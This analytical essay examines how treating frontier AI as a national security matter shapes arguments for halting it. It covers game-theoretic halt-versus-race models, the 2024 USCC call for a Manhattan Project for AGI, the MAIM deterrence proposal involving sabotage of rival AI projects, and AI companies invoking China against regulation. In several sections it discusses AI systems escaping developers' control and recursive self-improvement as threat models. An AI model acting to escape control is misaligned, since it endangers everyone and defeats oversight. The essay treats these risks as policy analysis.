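# Treating frontier AI as a national security matter, and what that does to the case for halting it

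## How a technology becomes a security matter, and why halting then looks like disarmament

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Companies in the United States and China do most of that work, and since 2023 researchers and campaigners have asked them to stop, at least for a while. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, trace this demand through two documents. More than 30,000 people signed a March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it will be safe and controllable. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Artificial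 general intelligence (AGI) is a lower threshold. Definitions differ, but it usually means a system at least as good as people at nearly all cognitive work.

The most common reply to calls for a halt is about China. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, responded to the October statement by pointing to Alibaba, whose chief executive had just announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. The institute argued that China would gain an enormous advantage if America alone stopped. This argument can be right even if superintelligence is exactly as dangerous as the campaigners believe, so more evidence of danger does not by itself answer it. But it does require people to believe that the safety of states depends on AI. People don't see any technology this way from the start, and political scientists have a theory of how they come to do so.

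### Securitization and its reversal

The theory took its standard form in 1998, when Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, shifted attention from security threats to the process they called securitization. Someone with standing, such as a president or an official commission, claims that a danger threatens the survival of something people value. If an audience accepts the claim, measures follow that ordinary politics would not have allowed, such as secrecy or emergency powers. Until then, the claim is only a "securitizing move". The thing under threat (the "referent object") is traditionally the state, but the 1998 book looked for threats in five sectors, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) lists as military, environmental, economic, societal and political.

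*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) stresses that a successful securitization shows only that the portrayal of a danger persuaded people, not that the danger is real. The school treats the word "security" as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, and E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* repeats the school's comparisons with placing a bet and naming a ship. An official who calls AI a national security matter is claiming a right to act outside the usual rules.

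The audience's importance is less settled than the sequence suggests. In his essay *Securitization and Desecuritization*, published three years before the book, Wæver held that an issue is by definition a security problem once elites declare it one. In the book's version, the audience can reject that claim. For AI, the audience includes the public and the legislature. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) adds the complication that security establishments can classify information and decide who takes part in strategic programs, so the people making the claim also control much of the evidence for it.

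With AI, exceptional measures may consist of lifting restrictions that would otherwise apply. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how the security framing turns policy choices with several legitimate answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make a similar complaint about military AI, where they see the race with China being used as a reason to accept weaker safety thresholds. Their historical comparison counts against the idea that a race leaves no choice. During the arms race with the Soviet Union, the engineer Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed explicit limits for nuclear power, with an upper bound of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

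Desecuritization is the return of an issue to ordinary politics, law and commerce. Wæver summed it up as "less security, more politics", and his main case was Cold War Europe. Communist governments in the East treated almost any contact with the West as a threat to their survival. In the 1970s, Western negotiators reassured them about their borders and their hold on power, which removed excuses for repression and let some contacts pass as normal. Wæver thinks this bargaining softened the system without bringing it down. The regimes fell more abruptly in 1989, when their own elites stopped believing in them, nobody wanted to call people back into line, and the claim of a security threat stopped persuading people. So an issue can stop being treated as a security matter through negotiation or because the claim of a threat no longer works. Wæver doubted that arguing for a better kind of security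 would have that effect.

### The rival's lead and the AI itself

A government that puts AI on the security agenda still has to say what the danger is. It can name the rival's lead, since China (or, seen from Beijing, the United States) might reach some decisive capability first and then dictate terms. Americans use "the lead" to mean how far the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones, usually in months. Or the government can name the AI itself, which could escape its developers' control and endanger the country that built it along with everyone else. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) takes the second view when it says the contest between the two countries decides "which nation superintelligence gets first".

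Both views assume very powerful AI but lead to opposite recommendations. If the danger is the rival's lead, moving faster offers protection, but if the danger is the AI itself, moving faster adds to a risk that the rival also faces.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found both in American discourse when they coded 25 official, technical and press texts. Statements by scientists mostly named humanity as the thing to protect. Government texts varied by institution. Language about militarization made up 10.67% of the coded passages in a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body, and 1.60% in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Language about regulation made up 3.34% in the report and 20.32% in the order. The corpus is small, and the counts measure what speakers said, not whether any audience accepted it.

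There are reasons to expect a rival government to draw more attention than the danger of an AI system going wrong. Wæver describes security as a field built around contests of will, in which one state tries to impose itself on another, and he doubted that environmental damage belonged there because nobody intends it. A rival government fits this description better than a malfunctioning system does, at least until the system behaves like an opponent. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also draw on a dissertation by Nathan Sears, who found that when great powers put national security first, attempts to treat a danger as a threat to all humanity tended to fail. They do not conclude that national framing is always harmful. A state that makes its AI developers screen out help with biological weapons also protects its neighbors, even if it acts only to protect itself.

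Naming the rival also sets off what international relations scholars call the security dilemma. One state arms because it feels unsafe, the other cannot be sure the arms are defensive and responds in kind, and both end up less safe. AI could produce a severe version of this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) starts from the assumption behind the strongest calls to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. To be decisive, that advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. A nuclear-armed rival that believed this would have reason to attack data centers or chip factories before the system was finished, so the attempt to gain security could provoke an attack.

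### Why halting looks like disarmament

In this debate, halting means stopping the training of more capable frontier models, while pacing means that developers deliberately hold back without stopping. A halt looks like disarmament only if a government believes all three claims that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out: advanced AI can confer a decisive strategic advantage, national security depends on who obtains it, and some other state is racing or soon will be. Anyone who accepts all three will see unilateral restraint, in which one state limits itself without a matching commitment from its rival, as giving up a decisive weapon while the rival keeps building it.

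The logic is that of a two-player game in which each state either halts or races. With illustrative payoffs, each state gets 3 if both halt and 2 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4 and one that halts alone gets 0. Racing is the better choice either way, because it earns 4 instead of 3 if the rival halts and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 2, although both would have preferred 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises to halt do not solve it, because each state gains by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own. The 0 represents the fear of disarmament, which is the belief that a state that stops while its rival continues loses everything it was trying to protect.

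So far racing carries no danger of its own. Let p be the probability that racing, by one state or both, ends in a catastrophe worth 0 to everyone. The first state's payoffs become:

| | Rival halts | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Halt** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4(1 − p) | 2(1 − p) |

Racing alone is worth less than 3 once p exceeds 25%. Above that point, a state that trusts its rival to halt does best by halting too. A state that expects its rival to race still races, since 2(1 − p) is greater than 0 whenever p is below 100%. Mutual halting and mutual racing are now both stable, because neither state gains by switching alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma and argue that superintelligence creates one. They reason that a technology able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces could also overwhelm its own makers, so anyone who believes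 it would bring that much military power must also believe it is dangerous to build.

That is a good argument against ignoring p, but it does not establish how large p is or how much trust a halt would require. If p is 30%, a state in the game above should halt only if it is about 88% sure that its rival will too. If p is 50%, it needs to be only 50% sure. Katzke and Futerman use payoffs that favor cooperation more: each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a side that defects alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. With those payoffs, an 11% chance that the rival will cooperate is enough. Their view that verification could be "far from perfect" depends a good deal on the gap between 10 for cooperating and 1 for racing.

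The tipping point also depends on the payoffs. It falls from 25% to 10% if the catastrophe is assigned a payoff of −6 instead of 0, because extinction is worse than defeat. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development beats safe development in every round, yet mutual safety yields a higher payoff over the whole race once the maximum risk exceeds about 13%.

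Roussel and colleagues give the fullest treatment of how bad the catastrophe has to be before a state would choose to halt. In their model, a state that wins by racing runs a 15% risk of losing control, and the harm from that loss is expressed as a multiple of the value of winning safely. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, their formulas give two thresholds. If the harm is below about 1.6 times the value of winning safely, both states race. Between 1.6 and roughly 8.9 times, the outcome depends on trust. Above that, each state halts whatever the other does. When one state is well ahead, the leader may also prefer to pause while the laggard takes the chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues present this as evidence that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest, which holds only if governments consider the catastrophe severe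 enough. The work is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute. A joint pause in their model also still ends with one state winning safely, so it describes a careful race as much as a halt.

### What the game leaves out

The players know the payoffs but cannot verify what the others are doing, which is most of the problem in an assurance game. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because training a superintelligence with current methods would require data centers large enough for satellites to spot. They concede that training spread over many sites, or much more efficient algorithms, would weaken this argument. Inspection also carries a risk, since whatever reveals compliance may also reveal military secrets. They expect superintelligence projects to be separate from civilian AI. This seems the weakest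 step in their argument, because the companies at the frontier train general-purpose models for sale, and Katzke and Futerman themselves say that the military and civilian uses of such models are nearly indistinguishable.

The choice between halting and racing also leaves out a middle option, which is to do more safety work while development continues. Roussel and colleagues suspect this option would be rational in a narrow range of conditions, but they have not modeled it.

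Disagreement about p is a bigger obstacle to a joint halt than uncertainty about it. Suppose Washington puts p at 40% and Beijing puts it at 10%. Beijing is still better off racing whatever Washington does. Washington can see this, so it expects a race and races too, even though it believes a joint halt would be better for both. Experts also disagree. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, while median forecasts of human extinction are around 5%. With the payoffs in the table, both the 10% threshold and the 5% median are well below the 25% needed to change the game.

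More players make a halt harder to sustain, because any one of them can spoil it. Each of the two "players" is also made up of people with different interests. Roussel and colleagues mention American presidents, who face an election every four years and may prefer a short-term advantage that the country as a whole should refuse.

### Three kinds of stop

Much confusion in this debate comes from using "stop" or "pause" for acts with very different strategic effects. A developer can halt training before a more capable model exists. It can withhold a finished model or withdraw one already on the market. The developer or its government can also restrict who may use a model while others continue to use it. An export control is a restriction of this last kind, since it legally requires a government license before a technology may go to foreign countries or persons.

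Only a halt in training gives up capability in the sense used in the game. A company that withholds a model still has it, and its engineers can use it to help build the next one. Restricting access can even help a country stay ahead in the race by keeping the model from its rival. A government that worries mainly about China may therefore withhold and restrict a great deal without disarming. For someone who worries about the AI itself, those measures address only part of the danger, because they can keep a dangerous tool from criminals but leave an uncontrollable system inside the laboratory. A rival can also check a halt in training more easily than a pledge to leave a finished model unused. A very large training site is hard to hide, whereas an unused model on a company's servers looks from outside much like one in constant use.

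### How far Washington has gone

Observers disagree about whether the United States has fully securitized AI or treats it as one more front in a general technology race. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, takes the first position. It describes a zero-sum, winner-takes-all outlook that "has seized Washington", including its think tanks, and warns that talk of an arms race has become self-fulfilling. Its best evidence is the export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment that began in October 2022. The United States imposed them alone and applied them to firms in other countries.

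In December 2024, just after an advisory commission to Congress had recommended a Manhattan Project-like program for AGI, Katzke and Futerman judged that the idea had not yet much influenced military or industrial policy. They thought most of Washington wanted something milder, a general technological advantage over China. *High vs. Low AGI* suggests why the stronger framing, in which AI is a matter of survival, might not take hold. As long as AI development consists mostly of published research, open-source software and rules negotiated among many parties, that framing doesn't fit people's everyday experience of it.

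Both sides have a case under the 1998 test. The chip controls were exceptional measures, and they were accepted. But they restricted China's access to hardware, and no comparable emergency regime governed what American companies could train at home. Washington had by then securitized its rival's access to AI much more thoroughly than AI itself.

The case for a halt depends on whether halting while the rival races is worth 0, as the table assumes. *Against racing to AGI* points out that a race has a finish line. If AI is instead a general competition, like the one over GDP, a state that stops for a time falls behind but can recover, so halting alone is worth more than 0. Suppose it is worth 1.5 if no catastrophe occurs, and each state that races adds its own independent risk p of catastrophe. Once p passes 25%, halting is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the state needs no treaty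 to justify it. If halting alone is worth 0, a state that expects its rival to race will race too at any p below 100%.

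## The 2024 call for a Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) formally recommended that Congress set up a program like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The USCC is a small legislative-branch body that Congress created in October 2000 to report each year on what economic ties with China mean for American security. Leaders of both parties in Congress appoint its twelve members, who have no power to spend money or make rules, but who receive classified briefings and can put findings in a classified annex. They held six public hearings with 59 expert witnesses for the 2024 report and approved the text unanimously. The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* marks ten of its 32 recommendations as the most important and lists the AGI program first.

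### What the commission asked for

The commissioners wanted Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". They defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". (The USCC website has "usurp" instead of "surpass".) A system that only equals people in every field would meet the first part of this definition but not the second, so the program had two possible goals.

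One of the recommendation's two specific measures concerned contracts. Congress normally funds agencies a year at a time, and the commissioners wanted the executive branch to have broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the program would have to run on contracts with AI companies. He also described the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program as contracts with industry. Under this plan the government would be a very large customer of private companies, rather than the operator of a secret desert town that the name "Manhattan Project" brings to mind.

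The other measure was a "DX rating". Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the government can rate an order DO or DX. Suppliers must fill rated orders before ordinary commercial ones, and DX orders before DO orders. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* explains that DX is for programs with "the highest national priority". The commissioners wanted the secretary of defense to give it to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", a phrase broad enough to cover chips, transformers and cooling equipment. If a factory made 1,000 transformers a year and the AGI program ordered 800 with a DX rating, utilities, hospitals and lower-rated military programs would share the remaining 200.

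The recommendation did not include a budget, a lead agency or any condition under which the program should slow down.

### The evidence of a Chinese race

USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter that makes the commissioners' case about AI, describes a Chinese government that wants to lead in AI and spends heavily on it. Chinese commentators called the 2017 defeat of the country's best Go player by Google's AlphaGo program a "Sputnik moment". Two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. By one estimate, state-led investment in semiconductors had passed $150 billion since 2014, and a new fund could bring the total to $197.5 billion. China was also developing AI for unmanned weapons and for faster decisions in battle.

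None of this amounts to a program to build AGI, and the commissioners did not think China was ahead. They called the two countries "neck-and-neck" across emerging technologies overall, but said China had had only "mixed success" in AI. The United States led in AI models and total computing power, and it led in advanced chips together with its partners. The commissioners cited an estimate that Chinese firms were around five years behind in high-volume production of the most advanced logic chips.

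Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who covers the AI industry, criticized the evidence on the day the report came out. He found only a handful of references to AGI in its 793 pages, all of them in the recommendations. Yet Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely read the 2017 plan as ordinary industrial policy. Its target, a domestic AI industry worth one trillion renminbi by 2030, was only slightly above existing market forecasts. He also listed technical mistakes, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a nonexistent product. He compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. New intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, while the Americans had dozens.

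The commission's technical mistakes, such as mislabeling a chatbot, are embarrassing but prove little about whether it was right about China's plans. The missing evidence matters more, though it isn't conclusive, since the commissioners had classified briefings and may have known more than they published. Later testimony supports Lovely on Beijing's intentions. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that achieving AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers, who want to put AI to use. Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions than the government, as Alibaba's roadmap to superintelligence shows.

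### The commissioners' case

Kuiken told his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time and not to count on the intelligence agencies to warn them, so his argument did not depend on proof of a Chinese program. At a hearing that The Washington Times (2024) covered, he said that if China got to AGI first, the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage". By this reasoning, if coming second is ruinous and permanent, even a modest chance that China is racing justifies a race, and a warning that arrives after China has pulled ahead is useless. Kuiken's warning looked more credible two months after the report, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones.

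This argument is flawed because no evidence could count against it. If the absence of a visible Chinese program is a reason to expect a surprise, nothing anyone could learn about China would justify slowing down.

The argument also leaves out the danger of the AI itself. When Axios asked about humans losing control of AGI, Kuiken accepted that there were risks along the way, but mainly answered, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week". His answer settles who should own AGI only if somebody can control it. On regulation, Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, told Axios he would worry more if the country were "asleep at the switch as China surged ahead". In terms of the game from the previous section, the commissioners treated halting alone as having a payoff of 0 and ignored p, the probability that racing ends in catastrophe.

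### Two earlier arguments

An earlier commission had also called for a national effort. Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Its executive director introduced the *Final Report*, published in March 2021, by describing a mission from Congress to maintain the American advantage in AI. The members warned that China could overtake the United States within a decade. They wanted the armed forces to be ready for AI by 2025 and federal spending on non-military AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. They also wanted more chip production at home and more technical staff in government.

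The 2021 commissioners proposed a program for a whole economy. They saw AI as a field with uses everywhere, and they described the competition as unlike the race to the moon, with no finish line.

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" if current trends continued. The computing power used to train the best models was growing roughly threefold a year, and better algorithms were adding about as much again, so training was becoming about ten times more effective each year. He thought companies could then run vast numbers of AGI systems as AI researchers and might fit a decade of progress into a year or less. This is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Aschenbrenner expected it to produce superintelligence and, with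 it, an overwhelming military advantage, so that a lead of a few months could be decisive.

He concluded that the government would not leave this to startups. He argued that security at the AI companies was so poor that China could steal the results. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the government would run a national effort, perhaps through contracts like those the Pentagon has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Kuiken later described something similar.

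Unlike the commissioners, Aschenbrenner made the danger of the AI itself part of his argument for racing. He argued that a lead of a year or two would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous stage and work on keeping control of the AI, which a two-month lead would not allow. He thought an international freeze would be unstable because a state that broke it could pull decisively ahead before anyone reacted. So his plan is to race now in order to be able to pause later. It fails if the rival speeds up in response, because the United States then loses the lead it needs for the pause. The commission's recommendation, five months later, called for a race but did not include a pause.

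### The sabotage objection

Schmidt, who had chaired the 2021 commission, became one of the best-known opponents of an AGI Manhattan Project. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, like Katzke and Futerman, started from the premise that superintelligence would be militarily decisive. They concluded that a rival would have reason to attack a crash project before it was finished. China would have to fear both an American victory and an American loss of control over the AI, and the project would be hard to hide because AI companies employ many foreign nationals. China could start with espionage, then covertly tamper with training runs, then launch cyberattacks on the power supply or the computers, and as a last resort bomb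 the data centers. In their view, advocates of a Manhattan Project assume that a rival facing permanent defeat would do none of this.

Declaring a crash program gives China more reason to sabotage it. We can illustrate this with some simple arithmetic of our own. Let s be China's estimate of the chance that the project ends in American dominance or disaster, d the chance that sabotage would prevent this, L the loss to China if it happens, and C the expected harm to China from American retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile for China when s × d × L is greater than C. If L is 100, C is 10 and d is 50%, that means s must exceed 20%. Announcing a national program to win the race to AGI gives China a reason to raise s.

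Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted to turn this threat into a system of deterrence. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If each superpower can cripple the other's project, and both know it, neither should make a bid for dominance. They thought the superpowers were already roughly in this position and proposed ways to make it more stable. Governments would say in advance which projects they would attack and how attacks would escalate. They would put large data centers far from cities so a strike would kill fewer people. They would also allow some inspection so neither side mistook ordinary commercial AI for a bid for superintelligence.

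MAIM is narrower than a halt. The United States would keep competing in AI, making more chips at home and keeping dangerous models away from terrorists. It would give up the rush to superintelligence, above all letting AI improve itself with little human involvement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought any attempt at this should be slow and closely supervised. They rejected a voluntary moratorium because no state could tell whether its rival's military was obeying it.

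The replies to MAIM can be sorted by the terms of the inequality. In a reply about s, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that superintelligence deterrence has an observability problem, because a rival can learn little about progress in algorithms by counting chips and data centers. It could miss a real breakthrough or attack over an imaginary one. A reply about d is that an attack might delay a project by only a few weeks, because developers can copy a finished model and spread training over several sites. The most serious reply, about C, came from Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, a research organization that works for the Pentagon, who challenged the parallel with nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which everyone will notice, whereas under MAIM it has to strike first,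 possibly on the soil of a nuclear power, at a project that has not yet harmed anyone.

Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered that deterrence has never required perfect detection or an exact red line, because a state only has to fear that its rival might act. They also argued that covert cyberattacks are much less dangerous than bombing.

That answer works better against Arnold than against the RAND critics, because if cyberattacks delay a project by only a few weeks, the attacking state must either escalate or give up. Beijing may also have little reason to sabotage anything. If Chan is right that it isn't aiming for AGI, its leaders may not believe that superintelligence is near or decisive, which would make s small. But an American crash program would be the best evidence they could get that they were wrong. So the objection to a Manhattan Project holds even if MAIM would fail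 as a policy.

### What Washington adopted

The main policies that followed kept the language of a race but did not include the AGI program. The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*, after a public consultation in which AI companies cited China as a reason to avoid regulation. The plan contained more than 90 actions on innovation, infrastructure and international policy, but no national project to build AGI. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* recounts that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, summarized the plan to a House committee in January 2026 as three priorities, which were removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. The export priority is hard to reconcile with the Manhattan Project, whose managers tried to keep the technology from everyone else.

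The plan's closest equivalent to a DX rating was a proposal for agreements giving the Pentagon priority access to computing power in a national emergency, whereas the commissioners had wanted AI to have priority in peacetime. The Pentagon also signed contracts with AI developers in 2025, but these were for military use of their models.

President Trump revived the comparison in November 2025, when his order creating the Genesis Mission called for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. But the order was meant to speed up science. It directed the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and data in one platform, train scientific models on it and use AI agents to test ideas in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. Much of this work could continue during a halt in frontier training, because scientists could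 keep using existing models.

In its 2025 report, the commission instead asked for a large national initiative centered on quantum technology, with AI alongside, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). It put another priority recommendation in a classified annex. Lokmat Times' *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* said this recommendation covered advanced technologies "including AI", although the commission's public wording did not mention AI. The annex could in principle repeat the call for an AGI program.

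By the time USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) came out on 18 November, Schriver was the commission's chair and Kuiken its vice chair. Both had defended the AGI program to Axios, but none of the new recommendations summarized in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) revives it. One would require independent security assessments and time-limited approval before Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could be used for sensitive purposes such as critical infrastructure. Another would make companies that sell advanced AI chips to China certify that the sales do not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs. Like the DX rating, this would give American AI priority. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) reports that the commissioners still saw a large gap in computing power, which they attributed mainly to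 American export restrictions. That finding supports chip controls more than it supports a crash program.

### Whether a state project would be easier to stop

The first argument for centralizing is that a halt is more likely to hold when fewer developers have to obey it. If five companies train frontier models and each independently has a 90% chance of obeying a halt, the chance that all five obey is only 59%. A single national project that was equally likely to obey would have a 90% chance of stopping, and a president could stop it with one order. Foreign inspectors would also have fewer places to visit.

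Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group, considered this question in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They agreed that merging the Western projects would end the race among them. They were unsure how it would affect the race with China, because a merged project might have a longer lead to use for safety work, or might frighten China into racing harder. They leaned against centralizing, mostly because it would give so few people so much power.

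A state project would also give people and organizations a stake in it, and they could be expected to defend it. Contractors would depend on its budget, and politicians would have tied national prestige to its success. Secrecy would protect it from outside critics, who could not see whether the original reason for it still held.

The Manhattan Project shows that a weapons program can continue after the threat that justified it is gone. The United States built the bomb because it feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that the Germans were nowhere near a weapon. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this, the only scientist known to have done so for reasons of conscience. Work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and in August the United States dropped two bombs on Japan.

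Apollo was also a state project with enormous prestige and a rival to beat, but its budget and goal were public. Astronauts landed on the moon in 1969, and in 1970 NASA cancelled the last three planned landings as its funding fell. So centralization alone does not make a project unstoppable. A project seems easier to stop when outsiders can see that the race is over. An AGI program would probably be closer to the Manhattan Project, since much of the work would be classified and there may be no equivalent of a moon landing after which everyone agrees to stop.

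The version the commission recommended would do little to make AI development easier to halt, which is the supposed advantage of centralizing it. Contracts and DX ratings would give the companies public money and first claim on equipment, creating a constituency for the project. The companies would keep their own staff, models and research programs. A president who wanted a halt could cancel the contracts, but the companies were training frontier models before they were offered any such contracts and could continue without them.

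## AI developers citing China against regulation

Washington did not adopt a crash program for AGI, but the fear of China behind the proposal was useful to companies with more modest requests. In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what President Trump's AI Action Plan should contain, and in particular how to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. The office published more than 10,000 replies, according to Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025). Companies could tell from the request which answers the office would welcome, so their submissions are better evidence of what they wanted from the government than of what they believed about China.

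### What five companies wanted

OpenAI (2025) built its whole submission around China. It described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and a narrowing American lead, although it rated DeepSeek's R1 as at best equal to several American models. Its main proposal was that developers would work with federal agencies to test their models, on a "purely voluntary" basis, and in return the federal government would shield them from state rules on frontier models. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures and argued that China gained from them, because states can enforce their laws more easily on American companies than on Chinese ones. It similarly argued that Chinese developers would train on copyrighted works whatever the law said, so if American developers lost the right to do so, "the race for AI is effectively over".

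OpenAI wanted the government to do more in other areas. It suggested extending the chip controls on China to more kinds of chips and to the components used to make them, and it called for worldwide bans on Huawei's AI chips. To speed up data center construction, it asked for "rated orders" on turbines and transformers, under the same priority system that the USCC had wanted for AI.

Anthropic (2025) also cited China, but mostly to ask for more rules. It wanted the government to control exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for sale to China, and to lower the limit on how many chips buyers in many other countries could order without a license. The limit was then 1,700 Nvidia H100s, worth about $40 million. It asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, the federal office that tested new models. It thought that if evidence showed critical national security risks, the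 government should require developers, including Anthropic, to test for them. One reason it gave was that R1 had answered most of Anthropic's questions about biological weapons, even when the malicious purpose was obvious. Anthropic wanted fewer obstacles to building power plants and to federal agencies' use of AI, but it did not ask Washington to override state laws.

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) called for federal law to replace a "chaotic patchwork" of state laws on frontier AI. Google took nearly the opposite position from Anthropic on exports, complaining that the Biden administration's last chip rule put "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies. Google also asked for broad rights to train on public data. It wrote of a "global AI competition" but hardly named China outside a passage on patents. Its requests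 for stricter rules included open data standards for government cloud services and action against software bundling, both of which reflected Google's old complaints against Microsoft.

Meta lets anyone download the weights of many of its models, the numbers needed to run or modify them. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* quotes Meta's warning that export controls on such models "would take the U.S. out of that race" with China. Meta also wanted Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted work is legal. But China can download Meta's models too, and Platformer pointed out that researchers had already used one of them, Llama, to build applications for the Chinese military.

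Amazon welcomed the finished plan in a statement that put energy and infrastructure first and appealed to American "global leadership". One of its executives argued that government regulation could limit AI's progress, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Executive Says Government Regulation of AI Could Limit Progress*. AI Progress (2025), a coalition, separately defended existing copyright law to the White House as essential to innovation.

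Meyer (2025) noted the disagreement over exports at the time in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation and how best*. Companies cited China as a reason to tighten chip controls, to loosen them and to leave open models alone. Each position also suited the company's business. Anthropic sells no chips, Google rents computing power abroad, and Meta gives models away. The main exception is Anthropic's support for required testing, which would have applied to Anthropic itself.

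### From Altman's testimony to the moratorium

On 8 May 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, had said when announcing the hearing that the way to beat China was to innovate, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Altman told the senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be "disastrous" for American leadership. He wanted a single, light federal framework and said he could hardly imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules.

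Two years earlier, Altman had told another Senate panel that he would create a federal agency to license the most capable models and revoke the licenses of developers that broke safety standards. Models became much more capable in those two years, so he is unlikely to have changed his mind because the danger had fallen. A narrower lead over China might explain the change, and Altman did say in 2025 that the lead was not large. But by then OpenAI also had far more money at stake, and the new administration had made clear that it disliked safety rules.

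Two weeks after the hearing, the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. The bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws that regulated AI. PYMNTS reported that the moratorium exempted laws that "remove legal impediments" to AI or "facilitate the deployment or operation" of it. The moratorium also exempted laws that placed no substantive requirement on an AI system's design, performance or documentation.

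In the Senate, Cruz made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband money, because the bill was moving under budget rules that exclude purely regulatory measures. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected. So did Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who called a ten-year ban too blunt. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican whose state of Tennessee protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it.

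The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted for removal once his deal with Blackburn had collapsed. The opponents mostly talked about protecting children and artists and about states' right to make their own laws, and the senators did not reject the race with China. In securitization theory's terms, much of the audience accepted that there was a threat but refused the exceptional measure.

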